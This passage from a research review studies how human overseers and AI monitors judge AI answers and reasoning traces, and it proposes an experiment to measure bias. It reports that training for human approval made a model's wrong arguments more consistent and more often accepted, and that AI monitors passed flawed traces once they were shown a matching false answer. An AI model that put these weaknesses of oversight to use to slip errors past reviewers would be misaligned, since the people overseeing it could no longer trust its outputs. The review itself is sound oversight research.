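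People miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people missed four times the share of targets when targets appeared in 1% of images instead of 50%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, people may need stronger evidence before reporting a rare target and may stop searching too early.

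*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) compared radiologists' decisions in ordinary screening with decisions about the same mammograms in a study where half of the women had cancer. The original radiologists caught 61% of the cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the healthy women, while the study radiologists caught 81% and cleared 67%. The study radiologists were different people and had less information about each patient, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference.

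When the study radiologists read the mammograms again with an AI set up for ordinary screening, they caught 75% of the cancers and cleared 86% of the healthy women. Both figures moved towards the AI's own results of 69% and 96%. The AI's advice seems to have influenced how readily they flagged a scan.

This research may not apply to AI errors, because judging an argument differs from looking for a weapon in a suitcase. If it does, overseers would accept more wrong answers at work than they do in experiments, and explanations that make errors easy to find would help less because people would stop reading sooner. The increase couldn't always be fourfold, since people in the science experiment already accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

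Some of the extra acceptance would be reasonable. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, a sign in the trace that is twice as common with wrong answers as with right ones should lower an overseer's confidence in the answer only from 99% to 98%. Even if accepting an error is ten times as bad as rechecking needlessly, she should recheck only when the sign is at least ten times as common with wrong answers. She could therefore accept most wrong answers without updating asymmetrically.

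A trial of an AI for reading lung tissue comes closer to these conditions. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists read cases with and without the AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), and the pathologists gave its wrong answer in 93 of those 120. Without its help, they had also been wrong in 81 of the 93 and right in the other 12.

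That is a small number of harmful changes, but there were few opportunities for them. The pathologists could have been right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so they switched to its wrong answer in at least 31% of the readings they had got right alone. Some of those changes may have happened by chance, since the two readings were four weeks apart. The trial also didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, so it can't show whether the rarity of the AI's errors made the pathologists less careful.

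Pay might counteract some of the effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards made people less likely to neglect rare targets. Researchers haven't tested whether rewards also make people less likely to neglect rare errors in reasoning traces.

| Condition | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Medium length | Better discrimination than short or long answers | Very weak; few errors, and length not randomised |
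| Confident wording | More acceptance | Moderate; two experiments |
| Delayed or optional reasoning | No clear effect | Weak; small groups |
| Similar examples | More acceptance of right and wrong advice | Moderate; one experiment |
| Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists | More right diagnoses accepted, about as many wrong ones | Weak to moderate; few wrong diagnoses |
| Sources that seem supportive | More acceptance of right and wrong answers | Weak; correlational |
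| Less experience | More acceptance of wrong advice | Moderate for AI advice, weak for explanations |
| Favourable attitude to AI | More acceptance | Moderate as a correlation; cause unclear |
| Pay for accuracy | Fewer errors accepted in mazes, no effect on emissions tables | Moderate; depends on the task and the payment |
| Extra work after a rejection | More acceptance | Fairly strong; large randomised experiment without explanations |
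| Time pressure | Slightly more reliance, no more harmful reversals | Weak; 28 experts |
| Fatigue | Unknown | No direct evidence |
| Rare errors | More errors missed | Strong in visual search; an extrapolation for overseers |

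## An experiment that would separate the views

Each existing experiment lacks something needed to tell the three views apart. Khanna and colleagues asked medical students for probabilities before and after the advice, but nobody graded the AI's explanations for mistakes. Park and colleagues planted mistakes in reasoning traces, but didn't ask people for their own view beforehand. A better experiment would record overseers' views before and after they see the AI's advice, and would vary whether the AI agrees with them, whether its answer is right, and whether its trace is sound.

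### The task

Each question has two possible answers, and each trial has three steps:

1. The participant picks an answer and states how likely it is to be right.
2. She sees the AI's output.
3. She picks an answer again and states a new probability.

The researchers tell participants that the AI is right 75% of the time and let them see this in practice rounds. The AI is then three times as likely to pick a given answer if that answer is right, so its advice should raise the log odds of the answer by ln 3, or about 1.10. The weight that a participant gives the advice is

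w = (log odds of the AI's answer afterwards − log odds beforehand) / ln 3

This is the log-odds equation from the gremlin and urn experiments, applied to one trial. Suppose an overseer is 70% sure of her own answer. With a weight of 1, her confidence rises to 87.5% if the AI agrees. If it disagrees, the probability she gives its answer rises from 30% to 56%, so she narrowly changes her mind.

The ln 3 figure holds only if the AI's mistakes are unrelated to hers. Suppose she is right on three questions in four, and the AI is right on 80% of those but only 60% of the rest. The AI is still 75% accurate overall, but it agrees with 80% of her right answers and 40% of her wrong ones. Agreement should therefore only double the odds that she is right, while disagreement should still triple the odds against her. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and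 trust formation*, showed that shared errors distort people's trust in an adviser when they get no feedback. To prevent shared errors, the researchers can collect several outputs for each question, some right and some wrong. After the participant's first answer, the computer shows her a right output 75% of the time, whether or not her answer was right.

On half of the questions, every participant sees only the AI's answer. On the rest, one group also sees the full trace, another a summary, and another text of equal length with no relevant content. Feature attributions need a separate task, such as predicting whether a borrower will repay, because a chart of inputs makes little sense for a maths problem. The computer selects what to show only after the participant's first answer, so the selection can't affect that answer. No participant sees the same question twice, a precaution Zhu and colleagues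 also took with their students.

### What each view predicts

Suppose participants who see only the AI's answer give it a weight of 0.9 when it agrees with them and 0.8 when it disagrees. The table shows the weights each view might predict when they also see a reasoning trace.

| Result | Right, agrees | Right, disagrees | Wrong, agrees | Wrong, disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
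| Trace, indiscriminate persuasion | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Trace, confirmatory asymmetry | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Trace, useful checking | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Under indiscriminate persuasion, the trace adds 0.4 to every weight, so the gap between agreeing and disagreeing advice stays at 0.1. Under confirmatory asymmetry, the trace adds weight only when the AI agrees, so the gap grows to 0.5. Only the increase of 0.4 is evidence of bias from the trace, because the gap is already 0.1 without it. Under useful checking, the trace creates a gap between right and wrong answers instead.

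The results could show a mixture of effects, and the design can measure each one. If overseers overrate what traces reveal, the gap between the weights they give to agreeing and disagreeing advice would stay about the same, so this wouldn't look like confirmatory asymmetry. A weight above 1 isn't a mistake in itself, since a trace can contain real evidence beyond the answer.

For a participant who starts 70% sure of her own answer, the weights produce these probabilities for the AI's answer:

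| Result | AI agrees | AI disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, answer only | 87.5% | 56% |
| Observed, answer only | 86% | 51% |
| Indiscriminate persuasion | 91% | 62% |
| Confirmatory asymmetry | 91% | 51% |

Under indiscriminate persuasion, the trace moves her about 5 percentage points when the AI agrees and 11 when it disagrees. It adds the same weight in both cases, so comparing percentage points would be misleading, as with the medical students.

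### What acceptance rates add

The researchers should also record whether participants accept the AI's answer. Suppose a participant's first answers are right 71% of the time, her confidence matches her accuracy, and her log odds follow a bell curve. If she accepts any answer that she thinks is more than 50% likely to be right, the weights above give these results:

| Result | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
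|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91% | 60% | 1.11 | −0.79 |
| Indiscriminate persuasion | 96% | 74% | 1.11 | −1.19 |
| Confirmatory asymmetry | 91% | 60% | 1.11 | −0.79 |
| Useful checking | 96% | 36% | 2.10 | −0.69 |

Useful checking raises discrimination (d'), while indiscriminate persuasion lowers the acceptance threshold (c). Neither measure detects confirmatory asymmetry here, because the trace adds weight only to answers that match the overseer's own, which she would have accepted anyway. The asymmetry shows up only in the probabilities she assigns to answers.

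The extra confidence can still do harm. If she has to be 90% sure before she approves an answer, and the trace raises her confidence from 86% to 91%, she will approve it instead of sending it for a second check. When she and the AI have made the same mistake, she will have skipped the last check that could have caught it.

A participant who sees 20 traces will see only about five wrong answers, and she may accept all of them. Her d' then cannot be calculated, because a share of 100% has no finite position on the bell curve. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends adding one half to the count and one to the total, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. It also recommends estimating d' from several sets of items.

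The same work gives a formula for the best threshold, which depends on the stakes. If three answers in four are right, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, an overseer should reject an answer only when the evidence is at least three times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad, the required ratio drops to 0.3. Whether a given c is sensible therefore depends on the job.

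### Flawed traces

A trace can reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Overseers should notice the flaw if they check the reasoning, but not if they check only the answer. If participants find flaws mainly in traces whose conclusions they disagree with, they will give flawed traces less weight mainly when the AI disagrees with them. That would suggest that people read less critically when they already agree, which is a more specific finding than that they discount opposing advice.

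Researchers can use mistakes that models made naturally or plant their own. Planted mistakes are easy to control but may not resemble real ones. Right answers with natural mistakes in the reasoning are scarce. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading AI models. Of these, 130 had a right answer and sound reasoning, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer with an error in the reasoning.

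Most of those 24 errors were harmless. Eight were in lines of thought that the model abandoned or later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were too small to change the answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two cases. In one of them, the model had to say whether a violin's resonance frequency would rise or fall. It correctly answered that the frequency would fall, but the reason it gave explains a fall in amplitude instead.

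Grading traces is also difficult. In a pilot, pairs of physicists agreed 86% of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step contained the first error. A sensible compromise is to use natural mistakes for the main comparison between right and wrong answers, and planted mistakes to get enough right answers with seriously flawed traces.

In maths, a wholly sound trace can't end in a wrong answer, because valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. The closest substitute is to attach a wrong conclusion to sound steps, as Friedman and colleagues did. This tests whether people compare the conclusion with the steps above it.

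Participants may not treat a flaw in the explanation as a reason to doubt the answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports that when an AI's answer is right but its explanation is flawed, most people try to reconcile the two rather than question the answer. Researchers should therefore ask some participants to mark the first false step as well as judge the answer. These participants should form a separate group, because asking people to look for mistakes may make them read more carefully.

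### Checking the reasoning or the conclusion

Yeadon and colleagues' main experiment shows one way to separate these two kinds of checking. They gave the physics solutions to eight AI monitors, models tasked with finding errors in another model's reasoning. Knowing the correct answer raised the monitors' balanced accuracy from 0.64 to 0.80. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed traces they flagged and the share of sound traces they passed.

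The improvement came from comparing final answers. When given the correct answer, the monitors flagged 30 percentage points more of the traces that ended in a wrong answer. They did no better on flawed traces that ended in the correct answer, flagging an estimated 8 points fewer, a drop that could be due to chance. A program that only compared final answers would have scored 0.89.

The researchers then kept each trace the same and varied only the answer they gave seven of the monitors as correct. For 82 traces with wrong answers, they presented the trace's own wrong answer as the correct one. The monitors flagged these traces 66 points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact first error unaided. It passed the trace in 98 of those cases after seeing the matching false answer, but in only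 two after seeing the true one.

Conversely, flagging rose by 58 points when the supposed correct answer conflicted with a sound trace. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor attributed the conflict to a nonexistent error in a reasoning step rather than to the conclusion.

People might do the same with their own first answers, but researchers can't assign beliefs at random. Participants who choose the wrong answer may know less about the subject and miss errors for that reason. Researchers could avoid this problem by using an answer key that is right nine times in ten and telling participants how accurate it is. Everyone would read the same trace, but the researchers would randomly give each participant a key that matches its conclusion, a key that conflicts with it, or no key.

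Some reaction to the key would be reasonable, since a conflict with a good key suggests a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues make the same point about their monitors. Which steps people mark as false is more informative. If people with a matching key find fewer of the false steps, or people with a conflicting key mark more sound steps as false, the conclusion is affecting how they read the reasoning.

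### Text with no relevant content

If a trace raises acceptance, the cause could be its argument or just the presence of a page of text. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, an experimenter with five pages to copy asked people at a library copier to let them go first. Sixty percent agreed when the experimenter gave no reason, 94% when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when the only reason given was having to make copies.

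*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested empty explanations in a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody chose it when the app gave no explanation, but four of ten did with an empty explanation and four of ten with a real one. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real explanations.

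With groups this small, chance would produce a split as uneven as 0 and 4 about 9% of the time. The supposedly empty explanation also had some content. It promised the best result from the recommended meal, and some participants gave that promise as their reason for choosing the salad. Still, Eiband and colleagues are right that comparing an explanation with no explanation can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of getting any explanation at all.

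Other experiments suggest that poor explanations can lower people's trust in an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, and fewer of them followed the AI's advice when it came with a bogus explanation. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them.

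The most complete set of controls comes from an experiment on AI models. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models judge answers to questions about images, with and without explanations.

| Explanation | Average change in c |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace for this answer | −0.45 |
| Plain justification for this answer | −0.39 |
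| Generic text | +0.08 |
| Trace from another question | +0.95 |

Plausible explanations made the models more likely to accept answers, with no clear change in d'. Generic text had little effect, so the presence of text wasn't enough to cause this shift. A trace from another question made the models much more likely to reject the answer, presumably because it looked like a malfunction, so it is a poor control.

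Repeating the conclusion isn't neutral either. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), one AI agent persuaded another 65.8% of the time with its real reasoning and 70.9% of the time when the researchers replaced that reasoning with one concluding sentence repeated to the same length.

For human participants, the control text should discuss the topic and the general method without favouring either answer. The researchers can test this by asking other people to guess from the text alone which answer the AI chose, and the guesses should be right about half the time. If this text raises the weights from 0.9 and 0.8 to 1.1 and 1.0, half of the 0.4 increase under indiscriminate persuasion comes from something other than the argument.

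The text should also be as long as the trace. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Correcting for length afterwards is risky, since an explanation may be longer because it contains more argument, and the correction would then remove part of the effect under study. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) makes this point about its own results.

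### Asking for a first answer

The researchers can't know whether the AI agrees with the participant unless she answers first, but answering first may change how she responds. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own.

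When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its output from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was significant only at the looser 10% level the researchers had chosen. The radiologists who answered first later revised only about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI had disagreed.

People who state an answer before seeing the AI's may defend it and give too little weight to advice that disagrees. Subtracting the results for bare answers corrects for this only if the effect is equally strong when the AI shows a trace. The experiment therefore needs another group that gives no first answer and only accepts or rejects the AI's. If traces change this group's acceptance of right and wrong answers about as much as they do for participants who answer first, the first answer probably isn't responsible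 for the result.

Participants also need a reason to take the first answer seriously. Pescetelli and Yeung gave no advice on 10 randomly chosen trials in every 50, so the first answer was sometimes final. The researchers can also choose the first or final probability at random and pay for it under the quadratic scoring rule. They should pay for accept-or-reject decisions separately. If those payments penalize accepted errors heavily, a participant may sensibly reject an answer that she thinks is 70% likely to be right, so her decision will no longer reveal her belief.

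### Ceilings and noisy reports

Suppose the scale stops at 99% and a participant is already 98% sure when the AI agrees with her. She should reach 99.5% if her weight is 1.3 and 99.2% if it is 0.9. In both cases she can report only 99%, so her weight appears to be 0.64. If a trace adds 0.4 to every weight, her reports will show the increase only when the AI disagrees with her. A trace that is equally persuasive in both directions will then appear to have an asymmetric effect, and a real confirmatory asymmetry will not show up in the data.

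Harder questions help, because they leave people less sure of their first answers. In the dot-counting task from *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis on advice, the computer keeps adjusting the difficulty so that each person's first answers are right about 71% of the time. Researchers can't adjust a maths problem so finely, but they can test questions beforehand and choose those that about 70% of people get right.

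Dropping trials with extreme first answers instead makes regression to the mean worse. People's reports are noisy, so an unusually high one tends to be followed by a more typical one. Suppose a participant is really 70% sure but happens to report 75%, then updates perfectly from 70%. If the AI agrees, she goes to 87.5%, and her weight appears to be 0.77. If it disagrees, she gives its answer a 56% chance, and her weight appears to be 1.23. She appears to favour evidence against her first answer, although she has no bias.

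The noise in first answers is the same whatever the computer shows next, so comparing traces with bare answers largely removes the problem. On some questions, the researchers should also ask for a second report without showing anything, to measure how much people's answers change on their own. Yeadon and colleagues used a similar control, asking their monitors to reconsider without new information.

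Two further checks are useful. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) added noise to people's reports to see whether the apparent biases survived. *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, an experiment on good and bad news, simulated people who follow Bayes' rule. The simulated people changed their beliefs more after bad news, while the real participants changed theirs more after good news. Comparing the participants' difference between good and bad news with zero, rather than with the simulated difference, would therefore have understated their bias.

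### Common measures of reliance

Most studies summarise people's behaviour with simpler measures, several of which Raees and Papangelis catalogue.

| Measure | What it counts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's | Includes answers she reached alone |
| Switching rate | First answers that she changes | Ignores whether the change helped |
| Overreliance and underreliance | Wrong advice accepted, right advice rejected | Treats reasonable bets as mistakes |
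| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance | Switches to right advice when wrong, refusals of wrong advice when right | Leaves out all agreements |
| Weight of advice | Share of the distance to the advice that she moves | Misleading for probabilities |

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance are popular because they show whether people changed their minds at the right times. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) combines them into a version of d' by counting useful switches as hits and harmful ones as false alarms. But these measures exclude cases where the advice agrees with the person, and confirmatory asymmetry appears partly in how people treat that advice.

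Testing the effects of explanations on right and wrong advice separately can also mislead. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that explanations significantly increased how often people followed right advice, from 69.9% to 74.6%, but didn't significantly change how often they overrode wrong advice. These two effects didn't differ significantly from each other, and the paper warns against reading them as evidence of better judgement. Researchers have to test the difference between the effects directly.

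Weight of advice is (final − first) / (advice − first). It suits numerical estimates, such as the share of tumour cells in an image. Rosbach and colleagues found an average of 0.51 for their pathologists, excluding cases where the first estimate equalled the AI's, because the formula would divide by zero. The measure works badly for probabilities. If we treat the AI's answer as advice to say 100%, someone who starts at 70% and follows Bayes' rule has a weight of advice of 0.58 when the AI agrees and 0.38 when it disagrees, so she would wrongly look strongly biased towards agreement.

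*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler fault in the usual measure of overreliance, which can penalize people for using the best strategy available to them. In the proposed experiment, participants are right 71% of the time and the AI 75%, so when they disagree, the AI is right about 55% of the time. A participant who can't tell the AI's good advice from its bad should therefore follow it every time. She would then accept all of its wrong answers, which would count as total overreliance under the usual measure.

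Guo and colleagues instead distinguish mistakes caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from mistakes caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the AI is right in 55 of 100 disagreements, and the traces contain enough information to settle them all. A participant follows the AI in 75 and gets 60 right. Someone who followed it equally often but chose the cases perfectly would get 80 right. So 20 of her 40 mistakes come from following the AI too often, and the other 20 from following it in the wrong cases.

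Trust ratings can't replace any of these measures. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations never raised the trust people reported. But when the system was moderately accurate, the way people changed their answers showed the most trust with faithful explanations and the most mistrust with random ones.

### How many people and questions

The effect of a trace varies across people and questions, so a persuasive trace on one physics problem is little evidence about traces in general. The analysis should therefore treat both people and questions as random effects, meaning samples from larger populations. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives each question its own baseline in its main tests. The experiment proposed here also needs to let the effect of the trace vary by question.

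For the added gap between agreeing and disagreeing advice, the variance of the estimate is roughly

variance = (v + p²) / N + q² / M

N is the number of people and M is the number of questions. The effect varies between people with a standard deviation of p and between questions with a standard deviation of q. The noise left after averaging one person's trials is v. Suppose each person answers 40 questions, half with a trace, and their weights vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then v is about 0.94. Suppose p and q are both 0.6. These standard deviations are guesses, and a pilot study should replace them.

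An 80% chance of detecting an added gap of 0.4 requires a standard error of at most 0.143. With 40 questions, that takes about 114 people for each form of explanation, or about 340 in all for the trace, the summary and the control text. Comparing the trace directly with the control text would take at least twice as many people per group. If the researchers draw each person's 40 questions from a pool of 100, the number of people needed for each form falls from 114 to about 78. With only 15 questions in total, no number of people would be enough.

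Recent experiments are much smaller. The one on science problems, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), had about 25 people per version. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) asked people for an answer at the start, after they saw the AI's answer, and after they saw its explanation, which separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. But its analysis of people's initial confidence had only 206 disagreements from 27 people. That was too little data to rule out that the type of support nearly halved the link between initial confidence and following the AI, or increased it by more than half.

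The most dangerous case, in which the participant and the AI are both wrong, is also the rarest. It will occur on about 7% of questions, or three in 40, and each participant will see a trace for only one or two of those. A group of 114 people would provide about 165 such trials with a trace, enough to estimate roughly how often a trace stops people from catching an error they share with the AI, but too few to compare kinds of flaw.

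## Ways to reduce the bias and what each has achieved

Many remedies for overreliance raise an overseer's threshold for accepting answers (c) without improving her ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'). An overseer who rejected half of all answers at random would also accept fewer wrong ones, but she would be no better at her job. A higher threshold can be worth having when accepted errors do serious harm, but telling her to be stricter might achieve it with less effort.

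### Making the overseer think first

Doctors use cognitive forcing functions, such as checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", to interrupt snap judgements. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied them to AI advice. In the experiment, 199 people looked at photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI suggested swaps, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. On one meal in four, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

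Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants saw them only after answering alone, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

| Measure | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient replaced, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient replaced when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
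| AI followed when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because people also followed fewer right suggestions, with the percentages implying a fall from about 72% to 67%. On those figures, d' rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2, so forcing made people somewhat better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, and stricter. When the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly.

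Everyone who got advice in this experiment also got an explanation, so forcing may have weakened the influence of the explanation or only that of the suggestion. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing as changing how much effort thinking takes, which would apply to both.

Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing functions make automation bias worse. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that researchers have tested these designs mostly in single sessions. With repeated use, overseers may stop paying attention during a 30-second delay.

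Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that the overseer has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. According to *AI Watchdog*, people who saw partial solutions accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, but complete solutions worked better still. That fits the maze experiments, where a complete route made the error easy to see. Hiding part of a useful explanation makes the overseer work harder and leaves her less to check.

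### Arguments for and against

Forcing designs make the overseer think, but *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) objects that they still explain only the option the machine recommends. Two-sided explanations, also called contrastive explanations, are meant to help her assess the alternatives too.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims, using Wikipedia, to be as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) wrote the explanations, and its verdicts were right for 78% of the claims.

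The table shows how often participants agreed with ChatGPT's verdict. Only those who saw a one-sided explanation, with or without passages, were shown the verdict.

| Help | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
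| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

In Si and colleagues' study, two-sided explanations raised people's threshold for accepting a verdict but hardly changed d', a measure of how well they separated true claims from false ones. Agreement with wrong verdicts fell by 21 points, which supports the study's conclusion that these explanations reduce overreliance, but agreement with right verdicts also fell by 14 points. With 16 people per group, the difference in d' is uncertain by about half a unit in either direction, so a moderate gain or loss is still possible.

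Participants most often said they chose whichever side argued better. This fails when the model argues well for a falsehood. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and stated that he was fifth when arguing against it. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell which is right. Two-sided explanations were more useful when the model couldn't argue one side and conceded the point. In about 27% of the comments, participants said that both sides had reached the same answer.

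In the experiment on science problems, two-sided explanations likewise differed from full reasoning traces mainly in the threshold.

A related design shows the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 122 questions about which GPT-5-mini was unsure. People's accuracy rose mainly on questions the AI had got right, from 43.5% to 60.9%, compared with a rise from 19.3% to 24.6% on those it had got wrong. Only the first gain was statistically significant, which the researchers interpret as overreliance. But the two gains don't clearly differ (17.4 points against 5.3, with an uncertainty of about 14 points on the difference), and accuracy didn't fall on the questions the AI had got wrong.

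### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets an overseer check a claim against something the model didn't write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested sources with 308 people, who each answered eight two-choice questions about little-known facts. An AI answered half of the questions correctly, and its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

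| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Discrimination (d') is below zero in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answer often looked more plausible. Explanations mainly lowered the threshold for accepting an answer. Sources raised d' by about 0.5 when Theta gave no explanation, well beyond chance, and by about 0.3 when it gave one (interval roughly −0.05 to 0.6). Sources also increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, which few other remedies have done.

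The result depends on good sources. Kim and colleagues found that the sources they used were real and relevant, but AI systems also cite pages that don't exist or don't support the claim. In Chanda and colleagues' study, dermatology physicians were more likely to abandon a right answer when sources seemed to support a wrong one.

Most participants also never opened a source (189 of 308). On questions Theta had got wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time when they clicked on a source and 24% when they didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful participants clicked more often. Showing the evidence directly, as Si and colleagues did with Wikipedia passages, avoids relying on clicks. Those passages produced a slightly higher d' than the one-sided explanation, but the difference is well within chance.

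Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally, and in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

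Developers can avoid removing contradictions from explanations and reasoning traces. A summary that tidies a trace may delete a contradiction that would have revealed an error. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training a model for human approval made its wrong arguments more consistent, and people accepted more of them. Kim and colleagues suggest highlighting contradictions for the reader but didn't test this.

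### Disclaimers and highlighted uncertainty

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three simpler remedies. They asked 400 people to answer two law school admission questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes wrong, and answered again.

One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify the information. Another group saw uncertain words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. For the third group, the AI argued for an answer without naming it, or left out the last step of its calculation.

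The table covers law school questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer.

| Version | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implied answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Answering first has limits, as the first row shows. The people in that row had all committed to an answer before seeing the advice, and they still gave it up for wrong advice more than half the time.

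Highlighting mostly raised the threshold. It marks words that the model predicted with low confidence, which are often not the false ones. A model may split its probability between "large" and "big" but give a wrong date high probability. The implied answers looked more promising here, but in the jar task they only made people more cautious. With ordinary advice, people moved towards good advice 91% of the time and towards bad advice 85%. When the last step was missing, the figures were 67% and 57%, and d' was slightly lower (0.26 against 0.30).

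The disclaimer was the only remedy that significantly improved what Bo and colleagues call appropriate reliance, the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio can also rise when people simply follow less advice of both kinds. An overseer who follows 80% of right advice and 66% of wrong advice scores 1.2. If she instead follows 50% and 33%, she scores 1.5, although her d' is about the same. With the disclaimer, d' did rise, so caution alone doesn't explain the improvement.

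The improvement might be due to chance, though. It was the only significant one of twelve comparisons between a remedy and ordinary advice, and it is based on two questions. There was no such improvement on the jars. Bo and colleagues add that people may learn to ignore a warning they see on every answer.

### Splitting the task

An overseer can't just copy the AI's answer if she has to supply parts of it herself. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each of the same 122 questions into smaller ones, about nine on average. The model answered them all, then passed the ones on which its confidence was below 80% to a person. It combined the person's answers with its own into a final answer.

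Splitting the task didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes. On questions the AI had originally got wrong, 20.5% of final answers were right, compared with 19.3% when people worked unaided. On questions the AI had originally got right, 35.8% of final answers were right, compared with 43.5% when people worked unaided, a drop that could be due to chance.

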